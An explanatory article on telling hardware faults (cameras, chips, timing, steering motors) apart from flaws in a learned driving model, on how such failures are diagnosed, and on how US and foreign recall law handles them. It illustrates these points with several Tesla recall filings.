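# Recalls and repairs when an AI system's failure comes from its hardware

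## How a machine can misbehave when its learned model is sound

Many cars, drones and robots now act on the output of a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusted during training. The learned part that turns sensor readings into actions is called the policy, and in some vehicles a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Such a machine can do something dangerous while its weights stay exactly as the developer trained them, because other parts, such as the sensors or the computer, can break, run late or meet conditions they cannot handle. People tend to suspect the weights even so. Here, a model is sound if it would have chosen an acceptable action given accurate and timely inputs and a computer that did its arithmetic correctly.

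### One control cycle

A self-driving car repeats the same loop many times a second. In *ROCAS*, a method for finding the causes of self-driving accidents, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024) describe the usual steps in this loop as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. One open-source driving program they examine runs its loop 20 times a second.

The loop starts when light passes through a lens onto an image sensor. Dirt, glare, a crack or too narrow a lens can spoil the picture. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tried public driving models on a full-size laboratory car. Its factory camera covered 24.7 degrees, but the models needed 64 to 110. The narrow view distorted the models' plans more on turns than on straight road. One model, which used three cameras, finished a 143-metre test route in all five trips. With its two side cameras blacked out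 and its weights unchanged, it left its lane in both trips.

Electronics then turn the sensor's signal into an image, and software attaches a timestamp. Later steps use that timestamp to work out where things are now, so a wrong one misplaces everything that moves. Even a correct timestamp can miss part of the delay. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) used a miniature car's camera to film a millisecond clock on a screen. An image took 27 milliseconds to reach the computer according to the timestamps, but 65 according to the filmed clock. Part of the difference came from the screen, and the rest came from the sensor's exposure and readout, which the timestamp does not cover.

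The network runs on a chip, and the chip can get the arithmetic wrong. *VAP* (2024), a paper on protecting autonomous machines from flipped bits in their hardware, treats the resulting crashes and hangs as the easy cases because a restart can be prescribed for them. When a wrong number looks plausible, nobody has a reason to restart the machine. A fault outside the network can also look like a flaw in it. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the car industry's safety standard for electronics, gives the example of a neuron that randomly changes its connection, and attributes this to an ordinary fault in the underlying software. The chip can also be slow. Huang and colleagues measured computing times on board the car that differed from the laboratory's by over 10% for three of five driving models, even though the weights, inputs and model of graphics processor were the same.

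A planner that picks a path from the network's output can use the wrong output. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo et al., 2026) gives a small example from ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. A planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds, based on the latest objects a detector has found. In one run the detector takes a little longer than usual, so the planner computes its command from image 2 instead of image 3, even though the code and inputs are the same as before.

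Motors turn a self-driving car's steering and apply its brakes, and they can jam, lag or pull to one side. *Beyond Planning* (2026) compares five controllers, the components that convert a planned path into steering and pedal commands, in a simulated left turn at night with a steering bias added. All five followed the same planner. The car crashed with one of them, a simple feedback controller.

The network may account for very little of the delay between camera and motor. On the miniature car, the median delay was 59.5 milliseconds, of which the network took 2.5 milliseconds, and the slowest frame took 308 milliseconds. That car sent its images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, so the proportions will not carry over to a road vehicle. On the full-size laboratory car, computing accounted for 1.03 seconds of a median total of 1.50 seconds with one large model. At motorway speed (30 metres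 per second), a car travels three metres for every tenth of a second of delay, whichever step causes it.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines widely used terms for describing how systems fail. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service, which for a car means wrong behaviour that someone outside could observe. An error is the wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so identifying one requires judgment. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors disappear before they do any harm. One component's failure reaches the next component as a fault. For example, when a camera delivers a bad image, the camera has failed and the network has received an external fault.

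Other documents define these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows a software standard that roughly reverses the order of fault and error. In that standard, an error can be a human mistake, and a fault is the manifestation of an error.

Engineers also sort causes into three kinds. A random hardware fault is a part breaking, wearing out or flipping a bit at an unpredictable time. The rates of the resulting failures are still predictable "with reasonable accuracy", according to *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a guide from the engineering-software firm Ansys. A systematic fault is a design or software flaw present in every unit that shares the design. The chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* adds that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar removes it. A functional insufficiency,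 the subject of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a limit of a sensor or model that causes harm even though everything works as designed.

An interaction failure needs both a hardware condition and a software or model condition, and does not occur with either alone. The closest term in ISO 26262 is the dual-point failure, which results from two independent faults. Interaction failures are a wider class, because each condition may be within its specification. A chip may run somewhat slowly when hot, as its data sheet allows, and a planner may never check how old an image is, because nobody asked for that. (The similar-sounding "interaction fault" of Avižienis and colleagues is something else, namely any fault that enters from outside during use, such as a cosmic ray or an operator's mistake.)

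Four invented cases show how well the definitions hold up.

| Case | Underlying condition | Error inside the system | Failure seen outside | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked lens | A stone chips the glass | A false line across the image | The car brakes on an empty road | Random hardware fault |
| Sun glare | Low sun, no defective part | White pixels where a pedestrian stands | The car does not slow down | Functional insufficiency |
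| Late frame | A busy chip delivers an image late | The planner works from old positions | The car brakes too late | Interaction failure or systematic fault |
| Worn steering motor | Years of friction | The wheels lag behind the commanded angle | The car runs wide in a bend | Random hardware fault, with dissent |

The cracked lens is the easiest case to classify, but even its classification depends on facts about other cars. If many lenses crack in the first frost because the bracket grips too tightly, the fault is systematic, but a single cracked lens would look the same whether or not the fault was systematic.

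Sun glare is harder to classify. The software firm itemis uses a camera that misses an obstacle in low sun as its textbook example of a functional insufficiency, since the camera performs exactly as specified. Whether the learned model is sound in such a case depends on what the image still contains. If a faint outline of a pedestrian survives, a better-trained network might find it, and then the weights are partly at fault. If the pixels are pure white, no training will help. Huang and colleagues state the general result that no policy working from a degraded signal can beat the best policy working from the original. How much degradation retraining can overcome has to be found by experiment. When they retrained one model on images that kept 60% of each dimension, it improved on turns about as much as it did with full images. Another model, with only 30% kept, fell short by at least 77% of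 the improvement that full images had allowed.

The same research includes two simulations relevant to the late frame. When the car held its last command until an overdue plan arrived, a leading model with a half-second deadline collided on 80 to 90% of routes. When the camera image instead froze in bursts of up to one or three seconds, but the model kept replanning with fresh speed and position, collisions stayed near their normal level. So lateness alone need not cause a crash. The collisions in the first simulation required both a slow computer and a control loop that replays old commands, which makes this an interaction failure. If every car of that design is slow in the same way, it is also a systematic fault, so it seems better to accept that the labels overlap than to force a choice.

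Engineers disagree about whether a failure from wear, like the worn motor's, is random. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, counts failures from degradation as random. An engineer writing in Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* does not accept that ageing, wear-out or fatigue are random. Both have a point, since no one can predict the date a particular motor will fail, but wear is a known process that a designer can plan for. The dispute matters in practice if the motor was too weak for the car from the start, because a new one of the same design will wear out just as fast.

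### Locating the cause by replay and substitution

Suppose a car swerves for no visible reason and its recorder kept everything. Engineers can run the same weights on the recorded inputs, using a computer they trust. If that computer also produces the swerve command, the fault is in the weights or the inputs, and someone has to look at the images to see whether they were corrupted or the model misread good ones. If it doesn't, the engineers suspect the car's own chip, its timing or its steering, and run other software on the suspect hardware. If that software misbehaves too, the hardware is probably at fault.

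*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a search of this kind in Facebook's data centres, where files were going missing after decompression. Engineers logged every step and traced the problem to one server, whose system logs showed no errors. They then reduced the job to a single thread, and finally to a single calculation. Processor core 59 always computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, yet it correctly gave 142 for the power of 52. Software that never used the affected values would have run correctly on this defective chip. So although failing the substitution test is strong evidence of a hardware fault, passing it is much weaker evidence that the hardware is sound.

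*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) explains, for one method of catching corrupted arithmetic, that two correct computations of the same product can differ slightly through rounding. Any comparison made in a replay therefore needs a tolerance. Tightening it to catch smaller corruptions makes it more likely that healthy chips will be flagged as faulty.

Timing faults are worse, because they may vanish on the second run. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (2026) describes how researchers found dangerous out-of-order sequences in Autoware.Auto, an open-source driving system that did not fix the order in which components received messages. In *RSLCPP* (2026), Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues present a software library that makes simulations produce identical results on different processors. But if a late frame caused the failure, a replay that removes all variation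 in timing also removes the late frame, unless the engineers feed in the recorded arrival times. A fault's failure to reappear also does not show that it came from hardware. Avižienis and colleagues group elusive software bugs and passing physical faults together as intermittent faults because they look so alike.

The method cannot single out one cause when a failure needs two conditions. For example, the hot, slow chip causes a failure only when the planner ignores an image's age. Replaying the case on a healthy computer produces no failure, which points to the chip. Running a more careful planner on the slow chip also produces no failure, which points to the planner. Both are causes, and repeating the same two tests cannot show which matters more.

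Feng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the software condition combined with an object in the street. A simulated car stopped in a roundabout because a red truck ahead raised its estimated need to brake to about 0.2, and the software braked at anything over 0.1. In replays, removing the truck or raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but raising the speed limit had no effect, so the technique does separate relevant conditions from irrelevant ones. The replays don't establish that the truck was the trigger and the threshold the misconfiguration, as Feng and colleagues label them. Those labels reflect a decision about which of the two an engineer ought to change, and it is a sensible one because engineers can change the threshold but can't keep red trucks off the road.

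Diagnosing these failures requires good records. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) examines incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The time on an incident report can be several minutes off, but automated analysis needs the right few seconds. The driving software's text log can also miss faults that began in another subsystem. In one incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a forbidden drop and, in some repeat runs, drove onto it. The person who reported it noticed that the truck had briefly exceeded its speed limit and blamed the speed control. But the software searched for undrivable ground only below a certain speed, so the overspeed had switched the search off. Without a record of that moment, the link would have been very hard to find. Even with the recordings and the eventual fixes, two company experts disagreed about how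 often an automated analysis had identified the defect. One accepted an explanation in nine of the twelve incidents, the other in four.

Some evidence of a hardware fault is never recorded. The steering servo on Couto and colleagues' miniature car doesn't report its position, so a recording contains only the angle the computer requested. If the servo wore out, a replay would still show good commands.

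### Why the location matters

Weights are a file, so a manufacturer can send a new version over the air to every car with a compatible computer, and every copy will be identical, including any mistake in it. Hardware can differ from car to car. Dixit and colleagues note that some chips pass their factory tests but fail within weeks or months in service, and that some chips age faster than others. Someone has to work out which cars have the bad part, get hold of them and replace it. Because that is slow and expensive, it is tempting to treat a hardware problem as something new weights could fix.

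The evidence for fixing hardware problems by retraining is discouraging. When Huang and colleagues timed models off the road, one model's computing time was almost unchanged after retraining, and another model ran 13% slower. On the laboratory car, they had to add a wider camera to make up for the narrow factory one. The three-camera model that had completed every trip drifted out of its lane on both trips after they retrained it on local data, even though its error on recorded drives had fallen. Two trips are a small sample, but the result is a reason to be cautious about retraining a model that already works.

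Hardware trouble does not always call for a new part, however. In the simulations with late plans, the car crashed often or drove almost normally depending on how the control loop used old information. The control loop is ordinary software, so a manufacturer can also update it over the air without changing the weights or opening the car.

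## What the law treats as a defect and as a remedy

US law treats an over-the-air update as a recall when a carmaker sends it to replace a control loop that causes crashes. In a recall, the manufacturer reports a safety problem to the government, tells the owners and fixes the problem for free. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates recalls under a 1966 law usually called the Safety Act.

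### Defects and noncompliances

Under section 30118 of the U.S. Code, *Notification of defects and noncompliance*, a manufacturer must start the recall process if it decides in good faith that a vehicle fails a federal safety standard (a noncompliance) or has a safety-related defect. Noncompliance is usually simpler to establish, because the standard sets out what the car must have or what test it must pass. A defect doesn't depend on any standard, so NHTSA can seek a recall of driving software that no standard covers.

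In an enforcement bulletin on automated safety technologies, NHTSA (2016) explained how it identifies defects, relying heavily on old court cases against General Motors. A part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". That number must be more than trivial, but it need not be a large share of the parts sold. The number required depends on how often comparable parts fail, how much the car's safety relies on the part and how badly people could get hurt.

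NHTSA does not have to explain why cars fail to show that they have a defect. If cars of one model keep swerving, their record of failures can be enough, whether the cause is in the weights, the chip or the steering. NHTSA's view is also that once the cause of a hazard in software is known, a defect exists even if nothing has failed yet. The defect must also create an unreasonable risk. For most defects this means a "non-negligible" number of future crashes or injuries, but for something like an engine fire or a loss of control, a very small number is enough.

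These legal tests don't match the engineers' categories. A systematic fault easily qualifies as a legal defect. One camera with a cracked lens usually doesn't, since manufacturers don't have to build cars that never fail, but an unusually high rate of cracked lenses might. Wear doesn't automatically excuse a manufacturer, because courts expect manufacturers to allow for owners who neglect maintenance. NHTSA also says that a need for impractical recalibration can itself be a defect. Because a defect can lie in the design, a functional insufficiency, such as a camera blinded by low sun, may also qualify.

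NHTSA also treats hardware and software as parts of one product. It counts software, including code and data, as motor vehicle equipment, and a defect in equipment may be a defect of the vehicle. The bulletin does not mention neural networks, but weights are data on any ordinary reading. A member of the public commenting on the draft warned that defects could arise when two systems fail to interact correctly, perhaps with no outward sign, and wanted manufacturers to monitor and report constantly. NHTSA did not adopt that proposal but left it open. The agency can therefore act on an interaction failure, but only after somebody notices it. The bulletin is guidance without the force of law, so a court could take a narrower view.

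A carmaker cannot pass responsibility for a faulty chip to the chip's supplier. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), usually cited as Part 573, makes the vehicle manufacturer responsible for all the equipment in the car at delivery. If several carmakers installed the same faulty part, the supplier and each carmaker must file a report.

### From complaint to recall

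Most recalls happen without a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 consumer complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, with only 88 formal investigations, according to its *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020). Staff rank a possible defect by how often it occurs, how severe an injury it could cause and whether a typical driver would notice it in time. In the agency's generic chart, a potentially fatal fault at the second of five frequency levels is rated green, the lowest rating, if it gives good warning, but red if it gives no noticeable warning. This should give higher priority to failures that drivers are unlikely to notice, such as a camera that degrades without an alert. But drivers can only complain about what they notice, so such a failure may look rare until there are crashes.

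If the evidence seems sufficient, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. Investigators send the manufacturer questions and analyse the answers together with complaints and crash records. If they need more information, they move to an engineering analysis, in which they can test parts, inspect vehicles and ask competitors for comparable data. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the first stage and 18 for the second, a long time for software that may change every few weeks.

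When the evidence points to a safety defect and the manufacturer hasn't acted, NHTSA can send a letter requesting a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can publish an initial decision, hear the company's objections, make a final decision and order the recall. The process seldom goes that far. Manufacturers usually file a recall during or after the investigation, and NHTSA calls these recalls "influenced". A recall that a company describes as voluntary may therefore have been prompted by NHTSA.

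The manufacturer has five working days to file a Part 573 report, but the start date is open to dispute. The statute refers to the company's own good-faith decision that a defect exists. NHTSA counts from when the company knew or should have known of the defect, because a company could otherwise gain time by delaying its decision. The difference matters for faults that involve both the model and the hardware, because engineers may spend months replaying recordings to find the cause when the crash record alone might already be enough to start the five days.

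The report must describe the defect and its risk, estimate how many vehicles have the defect, and set out the planned remedy. The manufacturer must also explain how the recalled vehicles differ from similar ones it left out, which can reveal that a problem affects only one version of a computer. A manufacturer reporting a noncompliance must supply its test results, while one reporting a defect must supply a chronology of the events behind its decision, including warranty claims and field reports. A defect report is therefore the company's own account, and it need not include the experiments that would let an outsider check the diagnosis.

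The manufacturer must notify owners within 60 days of the report. If the parts aren't ready by then, it sends one letter about the danger and another when the repair is available. Owners can ignore both letters, which lowers recall completion rates. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) would let owners ask for electronic notices only. The committee sent the bill to the House floor, as Ratchet+Wrench reported in *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote*.

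### Repair, replacement or refund

Under Section 30120 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the manufacturer can choose to repair the vehicle, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the purchase price less depreciation. If it chooses repair but doesn't repair the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the price. Failure to repair the vehicle adequately within 60 days after the owner presents it counts as evidence that the manufacturer has taken too long, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The right to a free remedy ends if the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years before the recall notice.

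Section 30120 does not specify where a repair happens or what tools it takes, so an over-the-air fix can be treated as a recall. In September 2021, Tesla sent many of its cars an update that helped its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, but it did not file a recall. NHTSA was already investigating collisions involving the system. In a letter of 12 October, NHTSA (2021) told the company that any manufacturer whose over-the-air update mitigates an unreasonable safety risk from a defect must also file a recall notice.

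In the letter, NHTSA told Tesla to state whether it would file a recall for the update and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons, but it did not rule that the update was a recall. NHTSA also asked whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each collision under investigation. Tesla could have argued that the update gave its cars a new ability, and that companies will improve their software less if every improvement counts as admitting a defect. That argument has some merit, because better software will nearly always prevent some crashes that the old software did not, but it would be hard to present the update as an optional extra if it would have prevented most of the collisions on NHTSA's list.

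In the same letter, NHTSA defined the system under investigation as the software, hardware, data and any related systems, on or off the vehicle, that contribute to its driver assistance. Under that definition, the company has to answer for both the weights and the camera.

Three weeks later, *Tesla Issues Recall For Over 11,000 Cars* (Loveday, 2021) reported a recall that fitted NHTSA's position. A communication error could make some Teslas give false collision warnings and brake unexpectedly. Tesla had already released a free over-the-air update, but it still filed the recall and planned to mail letters to the owners. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that NHTSA's letter had an effect.

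Calling an update a recall brings a public report, a chronology, notices to owners and eight quarterly progress reports, even when the cars have already received the update. An ordinary update can change how a car brakes without giving outsiders much to examine. The statute doesn't fit over-the-air updates perfectly. For example, the 60-day test for an adequate repair starts when an owner presents the vehicle, which doesn't happen with an over-the-air update.

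Software updates cannot fix every problem. In July 2026 Tesla filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V445* (2026), which covers 15 cars: twelve Model 3s and three Model Ys. Tesla had built them in Shanghai or Berlin to Canadian standards but wrongly certified to customers that they met the US standards required for import. The cars have no knee airbags, so they do not meet US requirements for protecting unbelted occupants. Tesla is to repurchase or replace those that customers have imported and registered in the United States. It knew of no injuries.

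This was a noncompliance and did not involve AI, but the remedy is relevant because software cannot supply an airbag, a wider lens or a second camera. Software can make up for a slow computer only if a leaner program could meet the deadline. A manufacturer might also disable the feature that needs the missing part. That could remove the danger, but the owner would have less than they bought, and section 30120 does not settle whether this is an adequate repair.

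The filing also shows how the deadlines work in practice. Tesla began its internal review on 28 April, decided on 29 June that the cars were noncompliant, and filed on 7 July, the fifth working day after the decision. It scheduled the owner letters for 5 September, exactly 60 days after the filing. Most of the delay in filing came before the decision, which Tesla treated as the start of the five-day period.

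### Drones, robots and surgical machines

NHTSA has authority only over motor vehicles and their equipment, so it sends complaints about off-road vehicles, for example, to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC).

A drone is legally an aircraft, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates it. When the FAA finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it can issue an airworthiness directive under Part 39 of its regulations. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows. The directive can require a new part or new software, and the FAA can also require the holder of the design approval to develop a fix. Unlike a car recall, a directive does not oblige the manufacturer to pay for the work.

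This system was built around aircraft with approved designs, which most small drones lack. A drone under 55 pounds that flies under the FAA's Part 107 rules needs no airworthiness certificate, and its pilot is responsible for checking that it is safe to fly. The FAA's proposed Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the pilot's sight, would give manufacturers more responsibility. They would follow standards accepted by the FAA and go through an airworthiness acceptance process, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The final rule was originally due in April 2026. The FAA sent a draft for White House review in July, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*, and Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported on 3 December that the rule was still under review.

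The CPSC covers home robots, such as vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. Its powers under the Consumer Product Safety Act resemble NHTSA's. Companies must promptly report defects that could create a substantial hazard, and after a hearing the commission can order a repair, replacement or refund. The act covers the whole product, so the same reporting duty applies to a robot mower that fails to stop whether the fault is in its sensor or its code. But the act excludes motor vehicles, medical devices and aircraft, so the FAA remains responsible for a family's drone.

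The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers. It has no standard specific to robots and relies on general machine-safety rules and the employer's duty to keep the workplace free of serious recognised hazards. An inspector can make a warehouse fence off a dangerous robot or stop using it, but OSHA can't make the robot's manufacturer replace an actuator or correct its model's weights.

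The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates surgical robots as medical devices. Part 806 of its regulations defines a "correction" to include repairing or modifying a device where it is used, which covers a software update to a robot in an operating theatre. A manufacturer that makes a correction to reduce a risk to health must report it within ten working days, and the FDA treats such corrections as recalls. The FDA can also order a recall if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death. NHTSA reached a similar position on updates by interpreting an older law.

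Suppose a company sells a humanoid robot that sometimes falls on people because its knee motor is too weak. If the robot is used in a home, the CPSC could order the company to fix it. If the same robot is used in a warehouse, OSHA could act only against the employer. If it carries linen in a hospital, it is still ordinary workplace equipment, because the FDA's authority depends on a medical purpose. The CPSC may be able to act if the company sells the model to households as well as businesses, but no federal agency can generally compel the maker to repair a robot sold only to industry. A worker may be able to sue the maker, but only after being injured.

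The Safety Act covers vehicles made primarily for public streets, roads and highways. It is also debatable whether this includes delivery robots designed for the pavement beside them.

### Rules in Europe and China

European law deals with the warehouse humanoid more directly. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires manufacturers to correct, withdraw or recall machines that do not conform. As adopted, it applies from 20 January 2027, so in December 2026 the Machinery Directive of 2006 still governs. The new regulation expressly includes software among safety components, and an outside body will have to assess some components that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Someone who alters a machine after sale, physically or digitally, in a way its maker did not plan can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard that requires significant new protection.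 The regulation does not cover aircraft or most road vehicles, which have their own rules.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers compensation and does not by itself get a machine repaired. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new directive defines software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, if this was within its control. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This could matter a great deal for interaction failures, because someone hit by a robot may not have to show whether an overheated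 chip or faulty planning software was to blame, which they would have little chance of doing.

UN Regulation 156 makes approval of a vehicle depend on how its manufacturer manages software updates. The manufacturer must check whether an update affects already-approved systems and whether it is compatible with the hardware of each car that will receive it. If an over-the-air update fails partway through, the car must return to the earlier version or enter a safe state. The EU has applied the regulation to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not use it, and American carmakers certify their own vehicles and generally need no approval before sending an update. The regulation contains no recall procedure, so the duty to fix a defect has to come from other laws.

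China regulates car software updates and recalls together. In November 2020 its market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, announced that carmakers must file information with it about over-the-air updates, and that an update to remove a defect requires a recall plan. This was eleven months before NHTSA's letter to Tesla. In February 2025 the regulator and the industry ministry issued a joint notice on the approval, recall and online updating of connected cars. A mandatory national standard on vehicle software updates, GB 44496, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

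## Tesla recall filings on computers, power and timing

The Part 573 reports that carmakers send to NHTSA are public, so they are a good source for finding failures caused at least partly by hardware. Six that Tesla filed between 2021 and 2026 concern a short circuit, two chips that stopped communicating, a delayed camera image, worn-out memory, an overheating processor and a damaged steering board. Only one of the six mentions neural networks, and in that case Tesla traced the problem to the link between the two chips.

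### A short circuit at power-up

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-002* (2025) covers 239,382 cars from model years 2023 to 2025. When one of these cars powers up, a reverse current may short-circuit the car computer's board, which disables the rear-view camera. A federal standard requires a rear view, so Tesla reported the failure as a noncompliance.

According to Electrek's *Tesla issues recall on over 200,000 vehicles for the self-driving computer failure*, the whole computer fails, so drivers lose active safety features, automatic wipers, GPS and range estimates as well as the camera. The driving model cannot run in such a car, whatever its weights, because the computer is dead. Electrek had been covering the failures for a month before the recall and found cases going back to July 2024, some of them in new cars that had driven only a few miles.

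Tesla's chronology starts on 21 November 2024, when the company noticed that it was replacing more computers because of shorted power components. From 26 November its engineers examined the low-voltage battery supply, hardware versions and software releases. By 20 December they had traced the shorts to software older than two particular releases. According to Tesla, specific software and specific hardware, "coupled with colder temperatures", could together increase the reverse current.

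This fits the definition of an interaction failure, with the board and the old software as the two conditions. The role of the cold is less clear. If the July failures had the same cause, cold weather made a short more likely but wasn't required.

Tesla could prevent the failure by changing either the board or the software, and the software was much quicker to change. It put a new power-up sequence into cars on the production line on 16 December and began sending it to customers on or shortly after 18 December, more than a week before it formally decided on a recall. New Model 3, Model S and Model X cars also received a different variant of the computer. Tesla did not explain that change, so it may or may not have been part of the fix.

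An update can't repair a board that has already shorted, so Tesla also had to identify which cars needed a new computer. In wording that Electrek quoted in January 2025, Tesla promised a free computer for any car that had shorted before the update or had suffered "stress that may lead to" a short. It was still trying to identify the stressed cars at that time. Tesla's March letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall* (2025), repeated this promise. By the amended April filing, Tesla had searched the data its cars send back and would instead replace the computer in any car that had set an alert indicative of the shorting failure.

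Checking for an alert is practical because Tesla can do it without seeing the car, but it may miss boards that the current had weakened but not shorted. The filing gives no figure for how many such boards the search would miss. According to the owner letter, the repair would take less than two hours, but Electrek reported that some customers were waiting months for a computer.

Tesla estimated that 2% of the recalled cars, or about 4,790, had the defect. By 30 December it had identified 887 warranty claims and 68 field reports. The claims amount to 0.37% of the cars, less than a fifth of the estimate. Both figures could be right. Much of the winter was still to come, although the update should have prevented most new cases. Some owners may not have complained yet, and the estimate may include boards that were damaged but still working. Tesla did not show how it arrived at 2%, so an outsider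 can't tell which explanation is right.

### Braking for nothing

Tesla filed the false-braking recall shortly after NHTSA's October 2021 letter about over-the-air fixes. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) covers 11,728 cars, all of which had installed firmware release 2021.36.5.2. Tesla had sent that release to a limited group of customers testing an early version of its Full Self-Driving software.

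According to the filing, the car has two chips that need to communicate, and one of them sleeps in Sentry Mode and Summon Standby Mode to save power. The new release broke the communication between the chips when the car woke from either mode. The neural networks that process video on the chip that had been asleep then ran "less consistently than expected". When other vehicles were nearby, the networks could output a negative velocity for an object. That could set off a collision warning or make the car brake hard for no reason, and the vehicle behind could then run into it.

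Tesla fixed this quickly. The filing gives parts of days but no clock times, so the hours here are estimates, counted from the firmware's release "late Saturday", 23 October, which I take to mean about 10 p.m. Customers began reporting false warnings and braking on Sunday morning, around hour 10. Within a few hours Tesla had cancelled the release for cars that hadn't installed it. On the others it switched off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, went back to an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening, around hour 22, its engineers could reproduce the failure reliably, had found the cause and had written a corrected release. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, around hour 35. On Tuesday Tesla decided to treat the matter as a recall.

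The interim measure left some drivers without automatic emergency braking until the correction arrived. Their cars would no longer brake for nothing, but they also wouldn't brake automatically for a real obstacle. That seems a reasonable trade for a day or so, but it would have been much harder to defend if the diagnosis had taken a month, as it did with the short circuits.

The diagnosis may have gone so quickly partly because the trigger was easy to repeat. Timing faults often vanish when engineers replay a recording, but here they could put a car to sleep and wake it up again. They also had good reason to suspect an update, since the trouble had started within hours of it.

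Tesla said the corrected release repairs the communication between the chips. It did not mention retraining, and less than a day would have left little time to retrain and test a video network. So the weights were most likely sound all along, although the filing doesn't explicitly rule out a change to them.

By 27 October Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, about one for every 300 cars, and it knew of no crashes. By 12 November every car in the recall had the corrected firmware or a later release. In Tesla's bulletin for technicians, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Correct False FCWs or AEBs* (2021), the whole repair is to read the firmware version on the touchscreen and update it if it is too old.

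### How a late or swapped image distorts speed

Tesla did not explain how networks that ran inconsistently produced negative velocities. Simple arithmetic can illustrate one way bad timing might cause this, but the illustration is not Tesla's account. A video network doesn't have to calculate speed with a formula, since it learns from examples what motion looks like.

Speed is distance divided by time. Suppose a camera takes an image every 0.05 seconds, and a car 15 metres ahead is pulling away at 10 metres per second. In the next image it is 15.5 metres away:

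(15.5 − 15.0) / 0.05 = 10 metres per second

Now suppose the computer misses that image and gets the following one, taken 0.1 seconds after the first, when the car ahead is 16 metres away. If the software still assumes that 0.05 seconds have passed, it gets twice the true speed:

(16.0 − 15.0) / 0.05 = 20 metres per second

If the computer instead receives the first two images in the wrong order, the distance seems to shrink:

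(15.0 − 15.5) / 0.05 = −10 metres per second

The car ahead now appears to be approaching at 10 metres per second. The two cars are 15 metres apart, so at that speed they would crash in a second and a half, and emergency braking would be the right response if the numbers were correct.

In this sum a late image can make the speed too large or too small, but it can't change the sign. The sign can change when the software adds the car's own speed to work out how fast an object is moving over the road. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a parked van 40 metres away, the van is 39 metres away after 0.05 seconds, so the gap is changing by −20 metres per second. Adding the car's 20 gives zero, the correct speed for a parked van. If the image is 0.05 seconds late, the van is 38 metres away and the gap seems to change by −40 metres per second. Adding 20 then gives −20, so the parked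 van appears to be driving towards the car at 20 metres per second.

So late images and swapped images could both produce a negative velocity, depending on what the velocity is relative to, which Tesla's filing doesn't define. In both cases, a good estimate of distance produces a dangerous estimate of speed because one time value is wrong. Putting a timestamp on each image and having the software check it would prevent all of the errors in this example.

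### Eleven seconds without a rear image

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) covers 218,868 cars with Hardware 3 (HW3), the driving computer that Tesla fitted until January 2024. The update to release 2026.8.6 delayed camera images, which could take up to 11 seconds after the car powered up to reach a unit called the MCU. A driver who shifted straight into reverse might see a blank screen for that long, which violates the same federal standard as the short circuits did.

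On 10 April 2026 Tesla's firmware engineers learned that one of the company's engineering cars was showing the rear image late. They stopped the firmware release the same day, and Tesla began sending out a corrected version on 11 April. From 13 to 24 April it analysed data from customers' cars to find how many were affected, and on 27 April it decided that the delay was a noncompliance. By 1 May it had identified 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related, and it knew of no collisions.

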